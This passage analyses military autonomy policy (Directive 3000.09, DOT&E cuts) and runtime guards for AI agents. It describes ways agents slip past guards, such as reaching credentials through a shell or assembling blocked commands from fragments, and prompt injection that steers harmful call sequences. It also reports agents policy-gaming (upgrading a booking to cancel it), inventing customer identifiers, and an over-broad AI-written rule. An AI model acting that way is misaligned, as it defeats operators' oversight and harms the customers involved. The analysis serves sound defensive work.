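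An assurance case sets out the combined argument in writing. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, who include staff of the Pentagon's AI office, want every case to support one main claim: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risks. For the towed boat, a simplified case for a narrower claim might look like this:

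- **Claim:** the boat will not move under its own power while it is under tow in harbour.
- **Reason 1:** the autonomy software cannot start the engine while the lock is on. *Evidence:* an analysis of the control circuit, and 300 attempted starts with the lock on, all unsuccessful.
- **Reason 2:** only a person on the boat can release the lock. *Evidence:* a circuit inspection, and tests in which the boat ignored every remote command.
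- **Reason 3:** the crew will notice if the lock is off. *Evidence:* trials in which ordinary crews had to read the display in bad light.
- **Assumptions:** the boat in use has the same circuit and software as the one tested, and nothing can press the button by accident.

The 300 attempts alone would only give an upper bound of 1% on the rate. The circuit analysis makes a much lower rate credible because it explains why the engine can't start. A formal proof or a runtime guard could also support a reason. Writing the reasons down makes gaps easier to find. Before the accident, the second reason would have had to be "nobody on the dock will release the lock by mistake", and a reviewer would probably have asked for evidence.

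Critics object that an assurance case can rationalise a decision already made, because its writers set out to support a conclusion and may look only for evidence in its favour. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, the British term for an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed key dangers.

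Defenders reply that approving a system without a written case is usually worse, because officials may be just as biased and nobody can examine their reasoning afterwards. Haddon-Cave could identify the errors in the Nimrod safety case partly because they were written down. Kapusta and colleagues want testers, operators and senior officials to be able to see the argument and evidence, and want developers to revalidate the system periodically and when something changes.

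Visibility helps only if somebody looks for reasons to reject the claim. In the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, a system is "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case. By that definition, stakeholders who badly want to field a system could make it assured by agreeing among themselves. The framework is also meant to speed up fielding, which adds to the pressure to agree. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing only where the reviewers are independent of the programme, can run their own tests and have the authority to refuse approval.

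## What Pentagon policy requires and who checks it

Pentagon policy sets out who may refuse approval to an autonomous weapon and what evidence they should see first. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (2012) issued on 21 November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive regulates how the armed forces design, test, approve and use autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

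### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it must be a particular group, such as a given formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a type of target.

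The Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the military intends to send only against targets picked by a person, arguably meets both definitions. Which definition applies matters because semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines or "cyberspace capabilities". It would therefore not cover the drone boat that capsized a Navy towboat in 2025, unless the drone boat was armed. It also would not cover an AI agent that the military used to break into an enemy's computers, however much damage the agent could do.

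### Human judgment over the use of force

The best-known rule in the directive is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every target, because a weapon that needed such approval would not be autonomous.

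This works only if the weapon keeps to the commander's decision. The directive therefore requires it to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles inside a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes. Using a clock and a navigation unit, a runtime guard could enforce both limits whatever the drone's neural network does, by flying the drone home when it reaches either one. But the guard could not tell a tank from a tractor without a separate way of recognising vehicles.

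Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, starting from a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Soldiers also shoot the wrong people, as Ramos acknowledges in the title. Comparing soldiers to machines requires an error rate for the machines, and before a war that can only come from testing.

### Testing before and after fielding

The directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. The tests must account for an enemy who adapts, and testers must analyse unexpected behaviour. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated and that failures are rare and have limited effects.

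The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so two programmes can both claim to comply while having very different amounts of evidence. If a weapon attacked only correct targets in 60 independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its rate of wrong attacks at about 5%. After 300 such trials, the bound would be 1%. The Department of Defense makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, since a weapon that never fired would never hit the wrong target. It also says that the standard of testing should reflect the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a radio jammer and a missile do very different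 harm when they fail.

After the first operational test, any change to the weapon must go through appropriate verification and testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon can move between them. For an armed version of the towed drone boat, the states might be locked, remotely controlled and autonomous. A software change that let the boat go straight from locked to autonomous might require a new operational test of the whole boat.

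This trigger suits hand-written software better than a neural network. Retraining the boat's vision network may change every weight in it without changing the boat's three states or how it moves between them. The general rule about changes would still require some testing, but the amount is discretionary. Much of that discretion belongs to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing operational tests.

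The directive also calls for testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is sensible because an enemy will look for weaknesses that developers will need to correct. In a war, however, developers might produce a new version every week, and each would need its own evidence. They could follow the retesting rule at that pace only if the tests were equally quick. The directive directs testers to use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible, which saves time but may miss rare failures.

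### Senior review and who may waive it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (being made available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

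At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a plan for realistic testing. At the second, they check the test results, whether operators can understand the controls, and whether someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. Each review also includes a legal assessment. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the version the officials approved.

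Some autonomous weapons are exempt. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can intervene qualifies because it defends a crewed vessel and fires only at objects. Similar defences for bases and uncrewed vehicles also qualify, as do non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects, such as jammers.

The table shows who decides on each of the directive's main requirements and who can waive it.

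| Requirement | Who decides whether the weapon meets it | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Review before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Deputy secretary of defense, in cases of urgent military need |
| Review before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Deputy secretary of defense, in cases of urgent military need |
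| Verification and realistic testing | The service or agency responsible for the weapon; DOT&E for programmes it oversees | The directive provides for no waiver |
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment | The service or agency, then the senior reviewers | The directive provides for no waiver |

A weapon that skips senior review under the waiver must still go through testing. But the waiver removes an important check, because the three officials would have confirmed that the tests took place and could have refused approval based on the results. A service in a hurry would then judge its own evidence, unless DOT&E was overseeing the programme.

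### Test data that developers never see

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, gives more detailed procedures for systems that use AI. DOT&E issued it on 9 December 2024. (Live fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.)

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to tune it. They share a third set, the test data, with the government's testers so that both evaluate the model consistently. Only the testers see the fourth set, the independent test data, which must not contain any example from the other three. This set should include familiar, unfamiliar and incorrect inputs, and use existing scenarios such as those in defence plans.

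An independent test set helps guard against a developer trying 20 versions until one passes. The set becomes less useful the more it is used, and the manual partly addresses this by calling for it to grow over time. A less obvious weakness is that the set may consist entirely of synthetic data. If the training data came from the same simulator, the network could pass because it learned the simulator's mistakes.

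Testing must also continue throughout the model's development and while the system is in service. Under the manual, testers must account for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces different models, and for the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on another computer. They must test the model as part of the complete system but may choose whether to test it by itself, which is the right emphasis for anything that operates in a closed loop.

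DOT&E can approve exceptions to these procedures for systems on its oversight list.

### The exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because the Department of Defense considers the test procedures for this type of AI the most mature. The manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, which Hamilton and colleagues used to train their docking agents, a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the language models behind today's AI agents.

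The manual therefore covers a network that labels vehicles in photographs, but not one that learned air combat by fighting millions of simulated opponents, or a language model that proposes targets or plans a mission. If an excluded model is part of a weapon, Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing. But testers have to devise the procedure themselves, and a developer who dislikes the result can dispute the method.

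I think the department was right to make this exclusion, because a detailed procedure that nobody knew to be adequate would have produced paperwork and false confidence. Still, the military has not waited for the procedures to mature. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, includes agentic AI among the military uses it examined. The department promised to update the manual once suitable procedures exist, but it set no date, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

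### The turn to speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the "Department of War", the administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to GAO, the strategy prioritizes speed, sets new timelines for AI development and calls for metrics of how new AI capabilities affect missions. Under it, the department should also use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

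In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). That deadline passed by the end of September, and as of early December the department had apparently not announced a new version. The 2023 text therefore seems to be still in force, although officials may have finished a revision without releasing it. The testing requirements in any revision are unknown.

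Tan argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. Even a small change could matter a great deal, because the definitions determine which weapons go to senior review. A revision could also considerably reduce testing without changing any of the wording on human judgment. For example, it could extend the deputy secretary's waiver to the testing rules, or limit retesting to changes that a service considers major.

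On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new organisation within the department that will buy and use drones and is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the first deadlines. Officials are to consult Congress about "service-like authorities" for the command by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

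The existing directive does not fit such a command well. It makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing the weapons they develop, while other combatant commanders have duties mainly as users of those weapons. A new command that developed its own drones would still have to follow the directive's general testing rules, but someone would need to specify who runs the tests and who checks them.

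Congress could put some requirements into law, which the department could not revise or waive by itself. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to ensure that people retain authority over the lethal use of force. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval does not make them law. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing other additions to the bill on 3 December. Even if Kelly's provision passes, testing would still be needed, because a person who authorises a strike may depend on a network to find the right target.

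### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The office approves plans for operational tests of major weapons, judges the results independently of the services and reports to Congress every year. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of the 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times (2026) reported.

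The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, breaks down the posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
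| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 posts instead of 126. The other 37 probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which covered policy and emerging technologies. If so, the office lost much of the staff best placed to work out how to test the kinds of AI that Manual 5000.101 leaves out.

The number of posts has partly recovered since June 2025, mostly in space and cyber. The air, naval and land areas, which would normally handle uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, had 48 posts before the order and 19 in January 2026.

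The office's workload also fell, though by less. Its oversight list had 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. That is about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and about four in January 2026. These ratios are crude because some posts are administrative and the figures exclude military staff. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others left because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

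DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They especially mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise. This is worrying for autonomy because jamming and false signals are among the easiest ways to push a drone outside its operating domain. A stopped support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

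DOT&E's coverage is weakest for the weapons that the services are buying fastest. The middle tier of acquisition is a fast track that lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active efforts on this track, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Military Times notes that the fast track is outside the office's formal mandate. Action officers feared that the services might use it to avoid operational and live fire tests.

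Directive 3000.09 should prevent this for autonomous weapons, because its testing rules apply regardless of how the military buys a weapon or whether DOT&E oversees it. But the rules are of limited use if an independent office looks at only 15 of the 110 efforts they cover. The directive also leaves DOT&E to direct data collection and further tests after a weapon's first operational test, which the office can hardly do for programmes it doesn't follow.

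GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes. Congress had separately given the office 60 days from the enactment of a 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not reported.

### Ten AI projects

GAO's October report gives a rare view inside individual AI projects. It surveyed ten officials, each from a project such as recognising targets, processing surveillance or supporting tactical decisions. It asked about six tenets of "responsible AI" that the department set out in a 2021 memo, which include verification and real-time monitoring. The results, as NPR reports them, were mixed:

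- Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets.
- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The six who had identified risks are no cause for alarm, because a team that looks for risks should find some. It would be more interesting to know what the other four had done to look for them. The answers about monitoring are more serious, because monitoring is how people would notice that the earlier evidence no longer applied. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

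Ten projects can't show how common these problems are across a department that reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The tenets have less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project could therefore ignore a tenet without breaking a binding rule, unless the project was a weapon and the directive required the same thing.

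The department's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The division's parent office, that of the chief digital and AI officer, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it was moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. GAO recommended that the department clarify the responsibilities of its forum on responsible AI and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

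### Whether faster fielding saves lives

Hegseth has made the case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon or safety system protects nobody while it is still in testing. Auto GCAS, for example, entered service some 20 years after it first worked and has since saved about one pilot a year. If it had saved pilots at the same rate during those years, perhaps 20 more would have survived. But the delay was mainly due to misread accident data, not slow testing.

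GAO noted in December 2025 that weapons programmes report that problems found in testing contribute to delays. Those problems would exist without the tests, so it would be odd to blame the tests for all of the lost time. GAO proposed reforming testing so that its results inform development from early on, rather than arriving when the product is nearly finished. That would probably save time without giving up evidence, but it needs experienced testers, and DOT&E now has fewer of them.

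Supporters of the cuts can also argue that DOT&E partly duplicated other people's work. Hegseth's order said that an internal review had found redundant functions, and put the savings at $300 million a year. The services have their own operational test agencies, and Directive 3000.09 already makes them responsible for testing. This is a fair argument for letting the services run the tests, but a less convincing one for letting them judge the results, because a service's testers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, whereas DOT&E reports directly to Congress. An outside reviewer also has less reason to assume from the start that a weapon is safe, as the Nimrod safety case did.

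Critics of the cuts expect faults to appear in combat instead of on a test range. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". Faults in combat can also slow adoption, because commanders may stop using a weapon after it fails once. The department argued similarly in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that trustworthy systems would overcome hesitancy and speed adoption.

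GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortcomings, but no confirmed example. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people will document fewer shortcomings even if there are just as many to find.

The case for speed is strongest for cheap, unarmed or purely defensive machines. If a small surveillance drone fails, the unit loses the drone, and field use quickly produces more data than a test range could. The case is much weaker for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because a failure may kill someone and may recur across a whole fleet. The directive allows for this difference by tying the standard of testing to the consequences of failure, which somebody has to judge for each weapon. For the 95 or so fast-track efforts that DOT&E does not oversee, that judgment falls mainly to the service buying the weapon, unless the weapon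 also requires senior review.

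## Runtime guards for software agents

The Pentagon's directive and guidebook on autonomy leave out agents that act only through software, so a company that deploys one must decide for itself which military techniques to borrow. Runtime assurance looks like the best candidate, because the Simplex proof should also hold when the untrusted controller is a language model.

### The argument and its premises

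Whether it does hold depends on everything else in the proof. The claim that runtime assurance carries over to AI agents needs five premises:

1. Someone can write down the harm as a condition on states that the guard can observe.
2. The guard can predict the effects of an action before the action runs.
3. A safe fallback is always available in time.
4. The guard is simpler than the agent and fails independently of it.
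5. Every consequential action passes through the guard.

If all five are true, a guard can keep an agent safe whatever the agent tries to do. The fourth is the main reason to expect the guard to work when the agent fails, though it is not strictly part of the Simplex proof.

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent access to the cloud account through which it rents computers, storage and a database. The agent can read files, change the database, send email and spend money on more computing. A guard between the agent and the account receives each command the agent proposes and runs it, blocks it or runs something else instead.

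### Writing down the harm

This guard has an advantage over one on an aircraft because its readings are exact. The database gives the precise number of customer records, and the billing page is correct to the cent. The shop can write rules such as "the customer table never loses more than 100 rows an hour" and "spending stays under $500 a day". The guard has to keep running totals, since ten purchases of $90 would each pass a $100 limit on single purchases. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks costs and permissions over a whole session.

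Other rules concern the order of events. Most of the defences that come with today's agents check one call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). But an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent through a harmful series of calls that each look ordinary. The remedy is to treat the log of past calls as part of the state. For example, the shop might require that

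for every deletion d, there is an earlier lookup l with l.customer = d.customer and l.open_orders = 0.

The guard can check this against the log, although the lookup must also be recent, because the customer may have placed an order since.

Harm is much harder to specify in a rule when it depends on meaning. A guard can search outgoing mail for card numbers, but that search would miss the shop's sales figures leaked in a paraphrase, and the same figures would be harmless in a message to the shop's auditor. The best remedy is a stricter condition that is easy to check, such as allowing mail only to approved addresses. This prevents most leaks, but the agent can no longer answer new customers, and it can still falsely promise an existing customer a refund.

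Even a precise rule can fail to prevent what it was written to prevent. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks. *Soteria* calls upgrading in order to cancel a workaround that the airline's policy does not permit. Yet the paper's own formula for cancellations is satisfied by any earlier lookup that shows business class, so it would apparently allow the workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

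### Predicting what a command will do

Effects can also be easier to predict in software than in the physical world, because a guard can sometimes try a command and then undo it, which is impossible with an aircraft's turn. Suppose an agent issues a command to delete accounts that nobody has used since 2020. It predicts that the command will remove 200 rows, but the database stores missing dates as the year 1900, so the command would remove 40,000. Many databases can run a command inside a transaction, a group of changes that can be canceled together before they become permanent. The guard runs the command in a transaction, counts the deleted rows and cancels the transaction because the count exceeds its limit. The guard doesn't need a model of the database because it tries the command on the real one.

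The advantage disappears when a command affects anything outside the database. A shell command may start a program that the agent just wrote, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no checker can decide for every possible program whether running it will delete a file. The guard in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) searches a program's source code for risky patterns, such as the command that removes files. A program that assembled the command from fragments would presumably get past a simple search. Running the program on an isolated copy of the account would be a better test, but it would not show whether customers would act on a misleading email.

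Guards for agents may also rely on tool contracts, which specify what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. He and colleagues assume that these contracts describe the tools correctly. Their system compares each result with the contract and aborts the task if the two don't match, but by then the call has run.

### Undoing and stopping

For the shop's database, a good counterpart to the recoverable set in Simplex is the set of states that a tested backup can restore. If the guard copies a table before the agent changes it and keeps the copy where the agent can't reach it, even deleting the whole table is only an inconvenience. Testing matters because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

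Restoring a backup loses more data the longer an error goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent corrupts the price list at 10:30, someone notices at 13:30, and the last clean backup is from 10:00. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour, restoring the whole database would erase 140 orders.

Once an agent has emailed a shop's customer list to a stranger, no command can bring it back. A runtime guard can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that it can still be stopped, but this helps only if a person or program checks the message during that time. Spending is only partly reversible, because the shop can switch off computers rented by mistake but still has to pay for the hours used. A daily limit therefore caps the loss without preventing it.

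In Hossain and colleagues' system, each step of an agent's plan is labeled reversible or irreversible, and a monitor checks the plan before any tool runs. The labels are useful but can be wrong. For example, a deletion labeled reversible may be permanent if last night's backup failed.

For most single commands, a runtime guard can fall back on blocking, because an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait a week without doing any damage. This is the best defence of the third premise, but it fails when earlier commands have left the account in a state that is unsafe to stay in.

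Suppose the agent is moving customers' addresses to a new table, a job known as a database migration:

1. It creates an empty address table.
2. It changes the shop's website to save new addresses there.
3. It copies the old addresses across, a few thousand at a time.
4. It changes the warehouse software to read the new table.
5. It deletes the old addresses.

During the third step, the copying exceeds an hourly limit on changed rows, and the guard stops the agent. The website now saves addresses in the new table while the warehouse still reads the old one. Parcels for customers who have just moved go to their previous address until somebody notices. The agent's commands would have been harmless if it had finished, so the stop caused the damage. Restoring a backup from before the migration would lose the addresses customers had entered since.

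A small migration can run in a single transaction, so stopping it does no harm. A large one may take hours, and holding a transaction open that long could block customers' orders.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about self-driving cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Switching off the controller in traffic is unsafe, so the car needs a trustworthy backup system that can bring it to a safe state. For the migration, the backup could be a set of tested scripts that either finish the job from any step or reverse it without losing new addresses. The guard should check that these scripts exist before it allows the first step, much as Black-Box Simplex accepts a command only with a complete backup plan.

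### A simpler guard with different faults

Hobbs and colleagues argue that a guard is generally easier to verify than the controller it monitors, because its designers can ignore performance and consider only safety. This is clearly true of a ten-line spending rule.

The guard's independence from the agent matters just as much. A guard that would otherwise miss one harmful command in 100 might miss half of all harmful commands if it runs a copy of the agent's model and reads the same planted instruction.

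Fixed rules make shared failures less likely but do not rule them out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* warns that the more discriminating rules depend on the contents of logs that an attacker can write to. Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based guard, cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

### Routes around the guard

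On an aircraft, designers can put the switch on the only connection to the control surfaces. The nearest equivalent for the shop is to run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access of its own, so that only the guard has the credentials for the cloud account. This is a strong defence of the fifth premise, and it needs only conventional security tools. A guard that only inspects the agent's tool calls is weaker, because an agent that has a shell and can read a password file can write a program that contacts the cloud provider directly.

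Even an isolated agent can act indirectly. It might add a row to a table of pending notices, and the shop's existing software might respond by emailing 40,000 customers. A coding agent also writes code for other people to use. If the shop installs checkout software the agent wrote, next month that software will run with the shop's own access and without the guard. The shop would have to treat installing the code as a consequential action and test it first, and testing can miss rare faults.

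### Fixed rules in practice

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec, a small language for writing guards. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a bank transfer, a rule could check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, request the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider.

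AgentSpec was tested on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The headline figure of over 90% apparently leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the fault that the instructions asked for. Without them, the rate is 91%. The rules did worst on programs that leak secrets through side effects such as timing, flagging three of 25.

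People then inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless, and let those run. That many false alarms is tolerable for risky instructions, but the test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt useful work.

In the household tests, a robot agent without rules completed up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, against pouring liquid onto things that should stay dry, covered 96 of the hazardous instructions. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds or less, while the average coding task took 25 seconds and the average household task took 10.

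These rules were written for known hazards, and general rules may interrupt far more often. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result from the formal monitoring study, in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Rules written by AI can also block harmless actions. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for Wang and colleagues caught 87% of the risky code, but one household rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

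AgentSpec usually acts just before a dangerous command runs. ProbGuard, a successor from largely the same team, learns from past runs which states tend to lead to a violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead in driving tests, without false alarms, and cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65%. Earlier warnings help with the third premise because they leave more time to reach a safe state.

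### Language models as guards

A language model can often judge whether an email to a customer is misleading, which a fixed rule can't do. It can also apply a policy written in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into formulas.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested such guards on two small open models in simulated airline and retail customer service. In each guarded run, the same model planned, acted and checked its own actions, so the guard was not independent. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections the system accepted the last version anyway.

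The guard intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but agents with a guard completed at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation. With the larger model and the retail policy, agents completed 21.5% of tasks, but only 0.6% without breaking a rule. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. When one customer refused to give personal details, an agent without a guard entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the system let it into an account. With both planning and checking, the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

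Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant finding on enforcement in their survey and attribute it to agents taking other unsafe routes after a block. The results show only that the guard failed to raise the rates of safe completion much. It did not cause the low rates, because the same models completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely without it. The 94% figure also can't cover every violation, because 93.7% of the larger model's retail runs contained an invented identifier. Forced acceptance after three rejections explains little of this, since it happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. The guard probably detected skipped steps but let most of the invented identifiers through.

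Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks raised task success on a similar benchmark, because they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

There are better learned guards, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines learned detectors with conventional code analysis. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of attacks in a security benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. That would stop most casual attacks, but if attempts succeeded independently at that rate, 40 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting through at least once. The shop would do better to use fixed rules for money, deletions and recipients, and a language model for the content of emails.

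### Proving a plan before acting on it

A guard that only blocks commands leaves the agent to find another way to finish its task. Soteria, designed by He and colleagues, is meant to give the agent that alternative. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart. A proof tool then checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and cannot get stuck. If the proof fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times. A separate monitor checks each call as the agent works, and when it blocks one, the plan shows the agent how to continue.

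The tests of Soteria covered 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and work with files. The table gives averages over four models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks without a violation, and the second is the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| Guard | Airline | Retail | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 36% | 88% / 33% | 51% / 5% |
| Language model (NeMo Guardrails) | 70% / 38% | 89% / 27% | 73% / 2% |
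| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 77% / 42% | 89% / 30% | 64% / 3% |
| Soteria | 100% / 70% | 100% / 57% | 100% / 14% |

The three scores of 100% show that the monitor works, but not that its formulas capture the airline's policy, because the researchers used the same formulas to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The researchers translated the rules into AgentSpec's format themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have got better results with it.

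The completion rates are better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, safe completions in retail rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. That gain seems to come mostly from better planning, since without a plan the model often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer over to a human. In the airline tasks the monitor mattered too, because two models with verified plans but no monitor still committed 12 and 22 violations.

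Soteria's lead over simple rules is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with one of the smaller models and allowed only three revisions, Soteria safely completed 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%. That difference could be due to chance. AgentSpec still had violations in about 9% of tasks.

Guarding agents with Soteria also reduced the share of file tasks they completed, from an average of 18% to 14% if violations are ignored. In the airline tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much to run as an agent without a guard, and planning typically added between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds to each turn of the conversation. In the file tasks, which needed only one plan each, Soteria was cheaper than using no guard.

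Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. This is encouraging for a shop that wants an agent to handle returns. But a coding agent with access to a whole cloud account can use far more commands, and many of its tasks have no standard procedure to base rules on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

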